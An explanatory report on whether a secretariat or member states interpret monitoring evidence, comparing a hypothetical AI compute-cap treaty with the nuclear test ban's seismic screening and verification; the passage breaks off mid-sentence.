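# Who interprets the signals in an international AI monitoring body: the secretariat or the member states

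## The three tasks of a monitoring body, and where AI monitoring stands

An international monitoring body gathers evidence on whether governments are keeping a treaty. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material. The nuclear test ban and the chemical weapons ban have their own bodies. Each body has a secretariat, a permanent international staff that answers to all the members rather than to one government. The member states fund the body, and some have satellites and analysts good enough to form their own opinion of the evidence. That evidence is often ambiguous, and the treaties differ on whether the staff or the governments decide what it means.

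No treaty limits the development of AI. If governments ever sign one, they will face the same choice over evidence about chips, data centres and training runs, which are the long computations that produce a new AI model.

### One alert

Suppose a treaty caps the amount of computing that anyone may use to train a new model. (*AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses a cap like this as its example.) Suppose also that meters on the power lines of large data centres send their readings to the treaty's secretariat. The operator of one site has declared that its chips answer questions from the public, so its power use should rise in the day and fall at night. Instead, for three weeks it stays near the maximum day and night, with short dips at regular intervals. A large training run might well produce this pattern.

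The site could also be running a climate simulation or training a model small enough to be legal, or a meter could be faulty. A power meter gives only indirect evidence of a set of chips' workload, the job they are running. The Lowy Institute article cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help tell AI training from other computing. Someone would still have to notice this site and then judge what it is running.

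Automated screening does that noticing. It sorts signals by fixed rules or with a trained model so that only some of them reach a human analyst. No monitoring body could do without it. Australia alone has 160 data centres, by the Lowy Institute's count, and checking each of them once a week would mean 8,320 checks a year. Some of those checks would produce false alarms, which are alerts set off by lawful or natural activity. If, hypothetically, a rule wrongly flagged one lawful week in a hundred, Australia would produce about 83 false alarms a year. A stricter rule that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would cut that to about eight, but it would also miss more real violations, because a cheat could disguise a run enough to stay under the threshold. Setting the threshold therefore means deciding how much cheating the treaty will tolerate in exchange for fewer wasted inspections, which is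 only partly an engineering decision.

The next task is data sharing. Raw data are the meters' measurements before anyone has filtered or interpreted them. Under the treaty, they could go to every member, stay inside the secretariat, or go to only a few governments. A government that receives only the flagged cases cannot check what the filter discarded. But a full power record from a data centre would probably show a competitor when a company trained its models and at roughly what scale, and companies and their governments would strongly resist disclosing that. Some governments will also have information that never enters the shared pool. They collect it through national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and the secretariat sees the results only if that state shares them.

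The remaining task is judging what happened and who is responsible. This involves three separate decisions, though people tend to call all of them "attribution".

### Identification, attribution and a finding of non-compliance

Identification means working out what kind of thing caused a signal. For the test ban, that might be an earthquake or an explosion. For the imagined data centre, it might be a training run above the cap, a climate simulation or a broken meter. This is a technical question that an analyst with enough data can sometimes settle.

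Attribution means identifying the person, company or government responsible. For AI, this could be much harder than finding the data centre. One company may own the site and rent its chips to a customer in another country, perhaps through a reseller. The practice is common enough that the US Commerce Department acted against it in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. When chips are rented this way, an analyst could be certain that a forbidden run took place but attribute it to the wrong country.

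A finding of non-compliance is a formal decision, usually by a vote of member states, that a state has broken the treaty. It doesn't follow automatically from the other two tasks. The government may not have known what a tenant on its territory was doing. It may have shut the run down within a day of hearing about it, or the treaty may contain an exemption that covers the case. These are legal and political questions, and consequences such as sanctions depend on the answers.

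Existing treaties differ in who makes the three decisions. The test ban's data centre screens and distributes signals but leaves governments to identify what caused them. In nuclear safeguards, the secretariat draws its own conclusions and a board of governments votes on non-compliance. The members of the chemical weapons body went further in 2018 and gave their secretariat the power to name an attacker.

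Four kinds of actor would share the work under an AI treaty. The secretariat would run the meters and the screening, and perhaps more. A council, a smaller group of member states that acts for the rest between full meetings, would hold the formal votes. Individual governments would interpret whatever data they received alongside their own intelligence. Companies would have no vote, but they hold the best evidence. The operator of the imagined site has logs of every job its chips ran and could resolve the alert in an afternoon if others trusted those logs.

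### Why the division matters

A secretariat that judges the evidence is open to accusations of bias, because its staff and budget come from member states, and an accused government will check the nationality of whoever signed the report. In return, members get a single analysis, done the same way for every state by people whose careers don't depend on any one government's foreign policy, which may be very valuable to a small state.

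If governments interpret the signals, the worry is that their interests will bias their judgments. The Lowy Institute article warns that a verifier which also hosts leading AI laboratories could be lenient with its own, or use an inspection to spy on rivals' methods. That worry is larger for AI than for most arms control, since the United States and China have the strongest laboratories and would also have some of the strongest intelligence services reading the data. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. An official who holds that view has a reason to read an ambiguous power trace from China as a violation, and his counterpart in Beijing has a similar reason to suspect American traces. Even without lying, each could bias the findings by resolving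 doubtful cases in the direction he already expects.

Equal access to raw data, such as meter readings, is of little use to a government with nobody who can interpret it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. A country that lacks the chips is unlikely to have a team trained to recognise a disguised training run. In a disputed case it would have to rely on the judgement of the secretariat or a more powerful ally, and only the ally could provide one if the secretariat had no mandate to judge.

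The Lowy Institute article suggests that states with technical skill but no frontier laboratories could take on more of the work, with Australia as the model. Australia hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test ban, the third most of any country, and has no frontier AI programme that stolen secrets would help. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to regard Australia, an American ally, as neutral. Many other countries with the right skills would face the same problem. Still, an ally without a laboratory to protect has one less motive to misread the data, and a group of such states from both camps might do better than any of them alone.

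### AI monitoring in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body collects measurements from data centres, screens them or judges what they mean. The nearest thing is a channel between the United States and China for reporting incidents, and the two governments have published very little about it.

At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, China and the United States said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a further AI dialogue in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's commerce ministry had just announced that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American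 one refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents". The two terms almost certainly mean the same thing, but neither quoted passage gives a test for what counts as an incident.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The same article described the alerts as warnings that each side sends about its own models.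 If that is right, each government does its own screening and identification, shares no raw data, and reports on itself. This could be very useful in an emergency that both sides want to contain, but it would not help with the imagined alert above, where the government with the suspicious data centre may have good reason to keep quiet.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published in early October on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, set out what the November US–China talks on AI would have to settle. The two sides needed to agree on a definition of a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if a government fails to report. These are bilateral versions of the questions of threshold, data sharing and non-compliance.

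Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. This agreement is newer than the September deal, but it concerns the use of weapons and does not require anyone to monitor training runs. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still listed the promised dialogue as due that month. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

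At the United Nations, the pressure comes mostly from Secretary-General António Guterres. In Barbados on November 23, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. His call for independent oversight suggests that he prefers a secretariat to national governments, though he did not say who would do the judging. He is leaving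 office, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

The UN has two new AI institutions to build on, both described in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments that first met in Geneva in July. GDN Online reported that the meeting was for discussion, not for negotiating a treaty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report there on AI's risks and opportunities. Guterres describes the panel as giving all countries the same evidence, which is part of what a secretariat does for a small state. But a body that had to rule on one company's data centre would need access and powers well beyond those needed to write a general report on AI.

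In September, Trump gathered several technology executives in Washington to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

More ambitious proposals call for an "IAEA for AI", a standing agency with inspectors. The idea came up in the race to succeed Guterres in September, when one candidate called for AI regulation akin to that for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks such an agency is unlikely. He said verification is technically almost impossible (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026), arguing that advanced projects may be secret and that AI has many users, often serves both civilian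 and military purposes, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

Most of that is a strong argument against policing the use of AI. It is weaker against a treaty that covers only the largest training runs, because those need large data centers and a great deal of electricity, and there are far fewer such data centers than there are AI users. His point about secrecy still applies to the narrower treaty. A government that hides its most advanced project will not volunteer its data center's power readings, and if the readings come from somewhere else, such as a rival's satellite, the other members have to decide whether to trust the rival.

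## How the nuclear test ban divides the work

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996, and 187 states have signed it. It is still not in force because all 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. In the meantime, a preparatory commission in Vienna, with its own secretariat, runs the monitoring system provisionally. Most people call the commission the CTBTO, after the organization it is preparing to set up.

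The test ban's evidence is a constant stream of readings from remote sensors, much as the imagined AI treaty's would be a stream of power readings. The finished network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). At the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified and eight more were complete but uncertified. Seismic stations measure ground movements, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air at frequencies too low for people to hear. All three produce waveform data. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material. Verification has taken around 80 per cent of a total of about $3.15 billion, according to figures CTBTO (2025) gave to a conference of signatories.

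### One tremor, from station to bulletin

Suppose someone sets off a small underground explosion. Seismic waves reach the nearest stations within minutes, and the primary stations send their recordings continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The centre is an office of analysts and computers inside the secretariat, unrelated to the data centres that run AI.

A program first processes the data from each station separately. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the standard seismic detector compares the average strength of the recording over a short stretch with its average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a preset threshold, the program registers a signal. The method does not depend on the shape of the wave, so it works on almost any disturbance, including many that are irrelevant to test-ban monitoring. The program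 also measures when the signal arrived, how large it was and which direction it came from.

Next, another program works out which signals at different stations came from the same event. This is hard because a typical day brings more than 100 earthquakes, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. The results go out in three successive lists. By one o'clock on Monday, member states have the first, which draws on the primary seismic stations and the hydroacoustic ones. The computers then use that list to request recordings from the auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request. The second list, ready by four o'clock, adds the auxiliary recordings and the infrasound data, which arrives later because sound travels slowly through the air. The third list, at six o'clock, adds any late data, and every step up to this point is automated.

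Analysts then check every event on the third list. They delete events that are not real, separate signals that the software wrongly merged, rejoin signals that it wrongly split, and search the recordings for events that it missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which gives each event's location, time, depth and magnitude. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, governments receive it within two days, which in this example means by noon on Wednesday. Software then filters out the events that look natural and lists the rest separately.

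A government that wants to react on Monday evening therefore has only the machine's version of events.

### What the analysts change

Analysts have to correct much of the software's event lists. In *Exploiting the skills of waveform data analysts*, Pearce and Spiliopoulos (2010), two members of the centre's staff, looked back over ten years of reviews. Analysts had rejected almost 30 per cent of the events on the third automatic list as invalid, substantially changed a further 50 per cent, and passed only about one in five more or less unchanged. About 20 per cent of the events on the reviewed list were ones that the software had missed and the analysts had put together themselves.

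Newer figures are similar. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali and Alamneh, 2025) found that events added by scanning the recordings made up about 17 per cent of the final bulletin. Kitov puts the software's share even lower, with only about 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin starting as entries on the automatic list. Analysts also correct single signals. At the main seismic arrays (groups of sensors that work together as one station), they changed the wave type that the software had assigned to 117,024 detections in 2023, about a third of the total, according to *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis* by Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues.

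An event that the analysts judge to be real appears in the bulletin sent to governments only if enough stations recorded it and its final form meets a fixed standard. By Ali and Alamneh's count, the analysts saved 1,019,870 events between 2000 and 2024, of which 815,005 met the standard. The official bulletin therefore listed about 89 events a day and left out about one saved event in five because the evidence was too thin. According to the CTBTO's guide, review cuts the number of events needing further attention by about half, a figure that probably covers both the invalid events and the thinly recorded ones.

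Missed events matter more than false ones for a test ban. Most of the missed events that analysts recover are below magnitude 4, and a state hiding a test would try to keep it small. North Korea's first test, in 2006, measured magnitude 4.1. Kitov, who re-examined signals from the region around China's Lop Nur test site in 2020, estimates that the bulletin for that region is incomplete below about magnitude 4, so it omits some small events even after human review.

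A newer program, NET-VISA, was intended mainly to reduce the misses. The older software, which dates from the 1990s, divides the Earth into a grid and tries out the combinations of signals that could have come from each cell. NET-VISA uses a probabilistic model, which includes estimates of how often events happen in each place, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size, how far measured arrival times usually stray from predicted ones, and how often a station registers something false. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues describe in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (2025) how the program then searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals together. For each candidate event, it compares the probability that the event happened with the probability that its signals are noise or the tail of another event, and drops the candidate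 if the second is more likely.

Over thirteen months from July 2018, the old software's list contained about 70 per cent of the events in the reviewed bulletin, and NET-VISA's contained about 86 per cent. False alarms, meaning listed events with no counterpart in the bulletin, made up 56 per cent of the old list and 53 per cent of the new one. Analysts therefore had fewer missed events to find, but still had many false ones to delete.

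The analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018 as a second check, after working through the old list. In 2025 Working Group B, the committee of the signatories' technical experts, agreed that NET-VISA's list should become the analysts' starting point. Member states will be able to see that list too.

One worry about the change was that a model that learns where events usually happen learns mostly from earthquakes, so it would rate a nuclear test in a place that never has them as improbable. The designers therefore gave every point on Earth some chance of an event, and they could check the result against North Korea's 2013 test. The unusual location took 12.7 points off that test's score, which was still above 800 because so many stations had recorded the explosion so clearly. That is reassuring for a test of that size, but a faint event recorded at three or four stations would have far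 less evidence to offset the same penalty.

Shashkin and colleagues report that the program's measure of error counts a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one. They also report that the program stopped relearning its estimates every week because experts feared that a faulty round of training could disrupt daily operations. The estimates now come from about ten years of data, and in an eight-week test the change barely affected accuracy, with the share of matching events going from 77 to 78 per cent. The secretariat's engineers set the ten-to-one ratio, which reflects the same trade-off between missed cheating and wasted effort as the AI example above, and the governments' experts approved the software. An AI treaty could copy that arrangement fairly easily, though a false alarm about a company's data centre would do more harm than a false earthquake, which takes up ten minutes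 of an analyst's time.

### The slower route for radioactive samples

Waveforms can show that an explosion took place, but they can't reliably show that it was nuclear. To confirm that, the centre needs radioactive particles or gases, which can take days or even weeks to drift to a station on the wind. If the explosion was deep underground and the rock contained it, little or nothing may escape.

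Once the material reaches a station, sampling, measuring, sending the data and processing it take at least two days and produce an automatic report. Analysts issue a reviewed report about three days after the sample was taken. The reports sort particle samples into categories. A sample in the highest category, Level 5, contains several substances from a list of 83 relevant ones at abnormally high concentrations (Gheddou, Kalinowski and Tomuta 2017).

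A sample doesn't show where its contents came from, so analysts use weather data to trace the air backwards from the station to the regions it may have crossed, or forwards from a suspected site to see which stations should detect something. In the example, governments would know the place and size of Monday's explosion by Wednesday but might wait until the following week or later for any sign that it was nuclear. That sign could be ambiguous, because civilian sources also release radioactive xenon, one of the gases the stations look for. The background level varies so much that the commission has kept mobile detectors in Japan to study it.

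### Who decides what the event was

Part I, paragraph 18 of the treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, requires the centre's products to be "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event". Those judgements, which this report calls identification, remain the responsibility of the states. The staff may report an event's place, depth, time and magnitude, and how well it fits the standard criteria for natural causes, but they may not announce on the organization's behalf that it was a bomb.

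Paragraph 20(c) makes this division less sharp by letting a state ask the centre for expert technical analysis "to help the State Party concerned to identify the source of specific events". The state can add its own data to the network's, and the service is free for reasonable efforts. The secretariat's experts may therefore do nearly all the work of identification, as long as a government asks them to. The result counts as that government's product but is available to every other member.

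This may be the most valuable clause in the protocol for a small state, which could have the best analysts in the field examine a case that worries it. But it would have to ask openly, so a government that asked Vienna to examine a tremor in a powerful neighbour's territory could expect the neighbour to find out. The clause also lets states add information from national technical means to the common pool, if they are willing to show at least the conclusions drawn from their intelligence. The centre is still writing the software to carry out such requests. The software will compare a new event's recordings with those of past events and estimate how the rock moved at the source, which helps to distinguish the outward push of an explosion from the slip of a fault.

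Under paragraph 21, a government can send the centre its own screening criteria, and the centre will run them automatically on its standard products and return the results. These results also count as the government's product, and the paragraph does not give other members access to them, so a state can apply a stricter test to one region without telling them which one. A state may also have its own algorithms installed on the centre's computers. By contrast, the special studies in paragraph 19, which either the organization or a state can request, serve only to improve measured values, such as an event's location.

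Under this arrangement, no government has to accept an international official's verdict about events on its own territory, which must have made the treaty easier to sign. But if two governments disagree about the same recording, no one in Vienna has the authority to tell the other members which of them is right.

### What governments do with the data

Without the evidence, states could make little use of their right to judge, so the protocol promises them all "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to the network's data, raw or processed. The CTBTO says the data belong to the member states. An authorised user in any signatory state can retrieve data and products through a secure account. The CTBTO's communications network carried about 36 gigabytes of them on an average day in 2025.

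To use them, a government designates a national data centre, usually an existing institution such as an earthquake service or a radiation protection agency. The centre's tasks include analysing the network's data independently, screening events and advising the national authorities (Chaari, Agrebi and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification*).

Belgium shows what this work involves for a country with good scientists and no nuclear weapons. Its national data centre concentrates on radioactive samples and shares the waveform work with the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In 2023 it reviewed 463 measurements of airborne particles that the Vienna centre had flagged, according to the Belgian National Data Centre's *Summary of activities in 2023*. Most were irrelevant to the treaty, and none of the rest gave a clear sign of a nuclear explosion. Six gas samples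 had unusual amounts or proportions of xenon, which the Belgian centre attributed to civilian sources. It also looked more closely at three unusual cases, including a little radioactive iodine on St Helena and traces of cerium at several stations in March. In 2024 it reviewed 325 particle measurements, according to *Technical and scientific activities of the Belgian Data Centre*.

Some 73 particle stations were working in 2023, and each sends one measurement a day, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*. If none fail, they produce roughly 26,600 measurements a year, so the Belgian review covered less than 2 per cent of them. Belgium was entitled to examine the rest, but in practice it relied on the secretariat's filter to choose where to look, and most countries with fewer specialists surely do the same. Open access is still useful because any member with enough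 skill can go back to the discarded measurements, so a secretariat that hid an embarrassing result could never be sure that nobody would check.

Many members lack the skill to analyse the data themselves. The CTBTO gives them training courses and free analysis software called "NDC in a box". In 2022 it added a programme, National Data Centres for All, which also installs computer equipment in the least developed, landlocked and small island states (CTBTO, *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*). By the end of 2025, 17 states had set up or revived a national centre through the programme, 19 had received equipment, and 13 had opened or reactivated their secure accounts. The two newest centres were in Somalia and Latvia. Latvia is a member of the European Union, so poverty is evidently not the only reason a government has gone so long without one.

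These totals count centres and machines, so they don't show whether a new centre has the skill to debate a doubtful tremor with American or Russian analysts as an equal. A few weeks of training seems unlikely to be enough. The secretariat is now examining how much the new centres use the data.

### Consultation and inspection

If a government suspects a test, the treaty encourages it to try, whenever possible, to clear the matter up with other states or through the organization before requesting an inspection. A state that another state questions directly has 48 hours to answer. According to Open Nuclear Network (2024), this process is the least prepared part of the verification system and has "received far less attention" than the sensors and the inspections. That neglect seems strange, because the system leaves judgement to governments and they will need some way of comparing their judgements.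 A government may also skip this step and request an inspection immediately, according to an analysis of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists.

Only a member state can request an on-site inspection. It may base the request on the network's data, its own national technical means or both, which gives states with good satellites more evidence to draw on. The Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect as voting against, and a suspected state avoids inspection if 22 members do not vote in favour.

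If the council approves the inspection, the secretariat takes over again. Its Director-General chooses the team from a list of inspectors, leaving out nationals of the accusing state and the inspected state. The team may have at most 40 people on the ground at a time, except during drilling. They may search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across, for 60 days, with a possible extension of up to 70 more. Because the area is so small, an error of 50 kilometres in the bulletin's location estimate could send the team to the wrong place.

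Inspectors try to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and collect facts that may help identify who was responsible, but the treaty leaves the conclusion about responsibility to others. The council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Serious cases can go to the conference of all the members or to the United Nations.

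The formal procedure for judging a suspected test has never been used, and it cannot be until the treaty is in force. There is no Executive Council to vote, and the inspectors have only taken part in exercises. The commission planned the next large exercise for 2026 in Namibia, the first of its kind since 2014. The screening and data sharing, however, have run every day for more than twenty years. When cases did come up, beginning with North Korea's six announced tests, national governments drew their own conclusions.

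## The dispute over screening seismic events

In Vienna, software filters the reviewed bulletin to set aside events that look like earthquakes or ordinary industrial blasts, a step called event screening. This gives governments a shorter list to examine, but an event on that list was not necessarily an explosion. Most events on it are probably earthquakes too small or too poorly recorded for any test to identify.

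The software can therefore rule out a nuclear test but cannot establish that a state conducted one, partly for physical reasons. Nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometres down, so an event at that depth must be natural. No seismic measurement shows as clearly that an event was a nuclear test, because a shallow tremor that resembles an explosion could be a quarry blast or an unusual earthquake.

The rest of the reason is that some mistakes are worse than others. As with missed signals, dropping a nuclear test from the list is far worse than leaving an earthquake on it, because every government that reads only the shortened list could miss the test. A secretariat that published a list of suspected explosions would also be accusing its own members, usually wrongly. Governments settled on this arrangement after two years of arguing about how much the centre should do for them.

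### Geneva, 1994 to 1996

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, negotiated the treaty from January 1994 to September 1996. Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) is a detailed history of the talks. She followed them for ACRONYM, a project of British non-governmental groups, and had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's work on a test ban, so her sympathies are mostly with the states that had no nuclear weapons. Bratt's *US Concept for a CTBT International Data Center* describes the American position from inside ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that was building a prototype of the centre in Virginia.

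Everyone wanted the centre to do more than pass on recordings. Bratt expected up to 10 gigabytes a day from more than 1,500 channels, an enormous amount in 1995. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reported that by early 1996 the delegations also agreed that every state should have equal access to the raw data and that only governments should judge compliance. They disagreed about how much the centre should sort the data before governments judged compliance.

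The United States wanted very little of the screening done jointly. In Bratt's design, the centre would detect and locate events and calculate the measurements that help to identify them, but it "would stop short of providing a final identification". Each government would then apply its own criteria to pick out the events it cared about. The centre would do more than forward data, but it would not give members a common list of clearly natural events.

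The United States could easily accept this arrangement because it was the only country with experience of running such a centre. In August 1995 only 10 of the prototype's 49 staff were international. ARPA was also passing the same software to the US Air Force's data centre, where Bratt expected it to improve American monitoring without extra analysts. Most other governments had nothing comparable.

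At the opposite extreme, a few states wanted the centre to tell them only about suspect events, according to ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). This would have meant less work for them, but it would have given the secretariat far more power, since its staff would have decided which events most governments heard about.

The Group of 21, the non-aligned countries in the conference, took a position between the two. They wanted "user friendly" reports with some analysis and at least a preliminary identification of clearly natural events. In June 1995 they said that the future organization should have "the capacity and the responsibility of analysing all data". ACRONYM pointed out that this did not necessarily contradict the American position, because "the organization" includes the member governments as well as the staff. In its view, Washington mainly wanted to spare the centre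 the risks of judging an event. Some non-aligned states would have liked the centre to say outright when someone had broken the treaty, but Johnson found no serious or lasting dispute on that point.

In February 1996 Ralph Alewine, the American delegate in charge of finding a compromise on the centre, put three options on paper. The option closest to the American position had no common screening. Each government would filter the data itself, or pay extra for the centre to do it by that government's criteria. Under a middle option, the centre would screen every event by criteria agreed among the members and also run national filters. The most ambitious option added experts on the centre's staff, who would examine and identify the events left after screening. That extra analysis would shrink the standard daily package from 50–100 megabytes to 5–10.

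Alewine presented the option without common screening as the cheapest for the organization. Other negotiators replied that it would be the most expensive for any country that wanted to participate fully in decisions, since each would have to build its own analysis facilities. Germany then became the first Western ally to oppose the Americans publicly. It thought it absurd for every member to duplicate work that the centre could do better. It also rejected the charge that expert identification would take over the governments' job, arguing that all the options were just different degrees of technical screening.

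The German argument is strong on cost but weaker on power. The members agree on a formula in advance, and it applies to every country's tremors before anyone knows which country they came from. An expert gives an opinion afterwards, when the staff know which country is involved, and that opinion carries the organization's name. The difference matters to an accused government even if the experts are only applying more of the same science.

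Germany's intervention nonetheless allowed the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, to propose an "enhanced option 2", which was Alewine's middle option with some extra technical help for governments. The United States and others accepted it in May 1996. ACRONYM had predicted in April that the issue would not break the treaty, because it was mostly about money and participation.

Delegations had a similar argument about what inspectors should report. Some wanted only data, some wanted data and a technical statement of what the data were characteristic of, and some wanted a technical conclusion as well. The majority preferred data with a statement, for much the same reasons.

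Doubts about screening also influenced the choice of sensors. China wanted the network to include about 60 detectors for the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion gives off. Lightning also produces a pulse, and others feared a high rate of false alarms. China's experts said software could tell the two apart, but the other delegations' experts were sceptical. The treaty's network has no such detectors.

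### What the treaty fixed and what it left open

The protocol, as reproduced by the U.S. Department of State, requires the centre to screen events by standard criteria and to show numerically in its bulletin how far each event meets or fails them. The centre must also use supplementary criteria where regions differ, since rock may carry seismic waves well in one region and absorb them in another. Expert identification remained only as the on-request service described above.

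Some governments apply their own screening criteria instead of having the secretariat in Vienna do it. Kenya's national data centre works through a ranked series of tests, each using the results of the one before (Mulwa, 2024). The tests were chosen partly because they are quick and easy to apply.

Annex 2 to the protocol, reproduced in Justice Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), lists the measurements that the standard criteria may use. The 11 for seismic events include location, depth, the relative strength of different kinds of wave, and whether the ground at a station first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Shorter lists cover sound in the sea, sound in the air, and radioactive material. The analysis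 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 2 to the Protocol* notes that the list is not exhaustive.

Annex 2 contains no thresholds. It lets the centre screen events by depth but does not specify how deep an event must be before the software sets it aside. The governments left the thresholds to an operational manual, which the preparatory commission was to draft and the first conference of the treaty's members was to approve.

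The argument over screening therefore moved to Vienna, where it became more technical. The commission held an experts' meeting on the subject in June 1998, and the results are in the UN's 13-page *Report of the IDC Technical Experts Meeting on Event Screening* (1998). Meanwhile, the prototype centre in Virginia was already screening events. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (Fisk, Bottone and colleagues, 2000) describes tests that used depth, a comparison of magnitudes, offshore location and certain regional waves. At about the same time, International Information Programs, a US government information service, reported that officials at the prototype were stressing that they "only provide raw data". This plainly understated the centre's role, since it was also developing rules to sort earthquakes from possible explosions.

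The members have still not formally adopted the criteria, and they cannot do so as the protocol prescribes until the treaty is in force and the first conference meets. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015), a conference paper, reported four criteria in use at the centre and described them all as "experimental provisional".

### Depth and magnitude

The depth test identifies events too deep to be man-made. The deepest hole anyone has drilled reached about 12 kilometres, so an event well below that is natural. But seismologists often cannot measure depth accurately, and the software should not clear an event if the uncertainty means it could have been near the surface. The test also does not help with the many earthquakes that are shallow.

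The magnitude test compares two measures of an event's size. The body-wave magnitude, mb, measures the strength of waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, measures the strength of waves that travel along its surface. When an earthquake and an underground explosion have the same mb, the earthquake usually has the larger Ms. A common explanation is that fault slip covers a larger area and takes longer than an explosion, which generates more long, slow surface waves. But the rule is based on observation, and according to the 2015 paper, its physical basis is still not fully understood.

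The centre's original rule drew a line at

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.20

and treated events above the line as earthquakes. It considered only events of mb 3.5 or more. Take an event with an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. The line gives 1.25 × 4.5 − 2.20, or about 3.43. Since 3.6 is higher, the event falls on the earthquake side, and the line alone would set it aside.

These are the real figures for North Korea's nuclear test of 25 May 2009.

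### The North Korean test that looked like an earthquake

The software screens out an event only if it lies above the screening line by more than the measurement uncertainty. The 2009 test lay only 0.17 above the line, which was within that uncertainty, so the bulletin marked it as "not screened out".

In *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, Koch checked the Ms of 3.6 against the recordings. It was an average from 15 stations, one of which had recorded no surface wave that stood out from the noise. Stations to the west and north-west of the test site gave consistently higher values than the others. Koch found seven more stations with usable surface waves, most of them in that direction, and the average rose to 3.74. Stations in Germany's network gave an average about 0.1 higher still. He concluded that, with these values, the centre might well have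 screened the test out.

More data would have made the rule perform worse. Nobody would have missed this test, because cleared events remain in the full bulletin and North Korea had announced it. But a government that relied on the screened list could have missed an unannounced test with the same signals.

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2021) cite reports that the magnitude test failed to identify some of the North Korean explosions. This is compatible with the 2009 bulletin if "failed" means that the explosions plotted among the earthquakes, even though the margin kept them on the list. The 2006 explosion was also very close to the line, and according to the 2015 paper, all three North Korean explosions up to then had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb.

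Three seismologists then revised the rule. One of them was Peter Marshall, of the British government's seismology group at Blacknest, who had coordinated the design of the monitoring network in Geneva. Selby, Marshall and Bower, in *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, list where their magnitudes came from, including studies published in the 1970s and stations much older than the treaty's network. The revised line from their 2012 paper is usually quoted as

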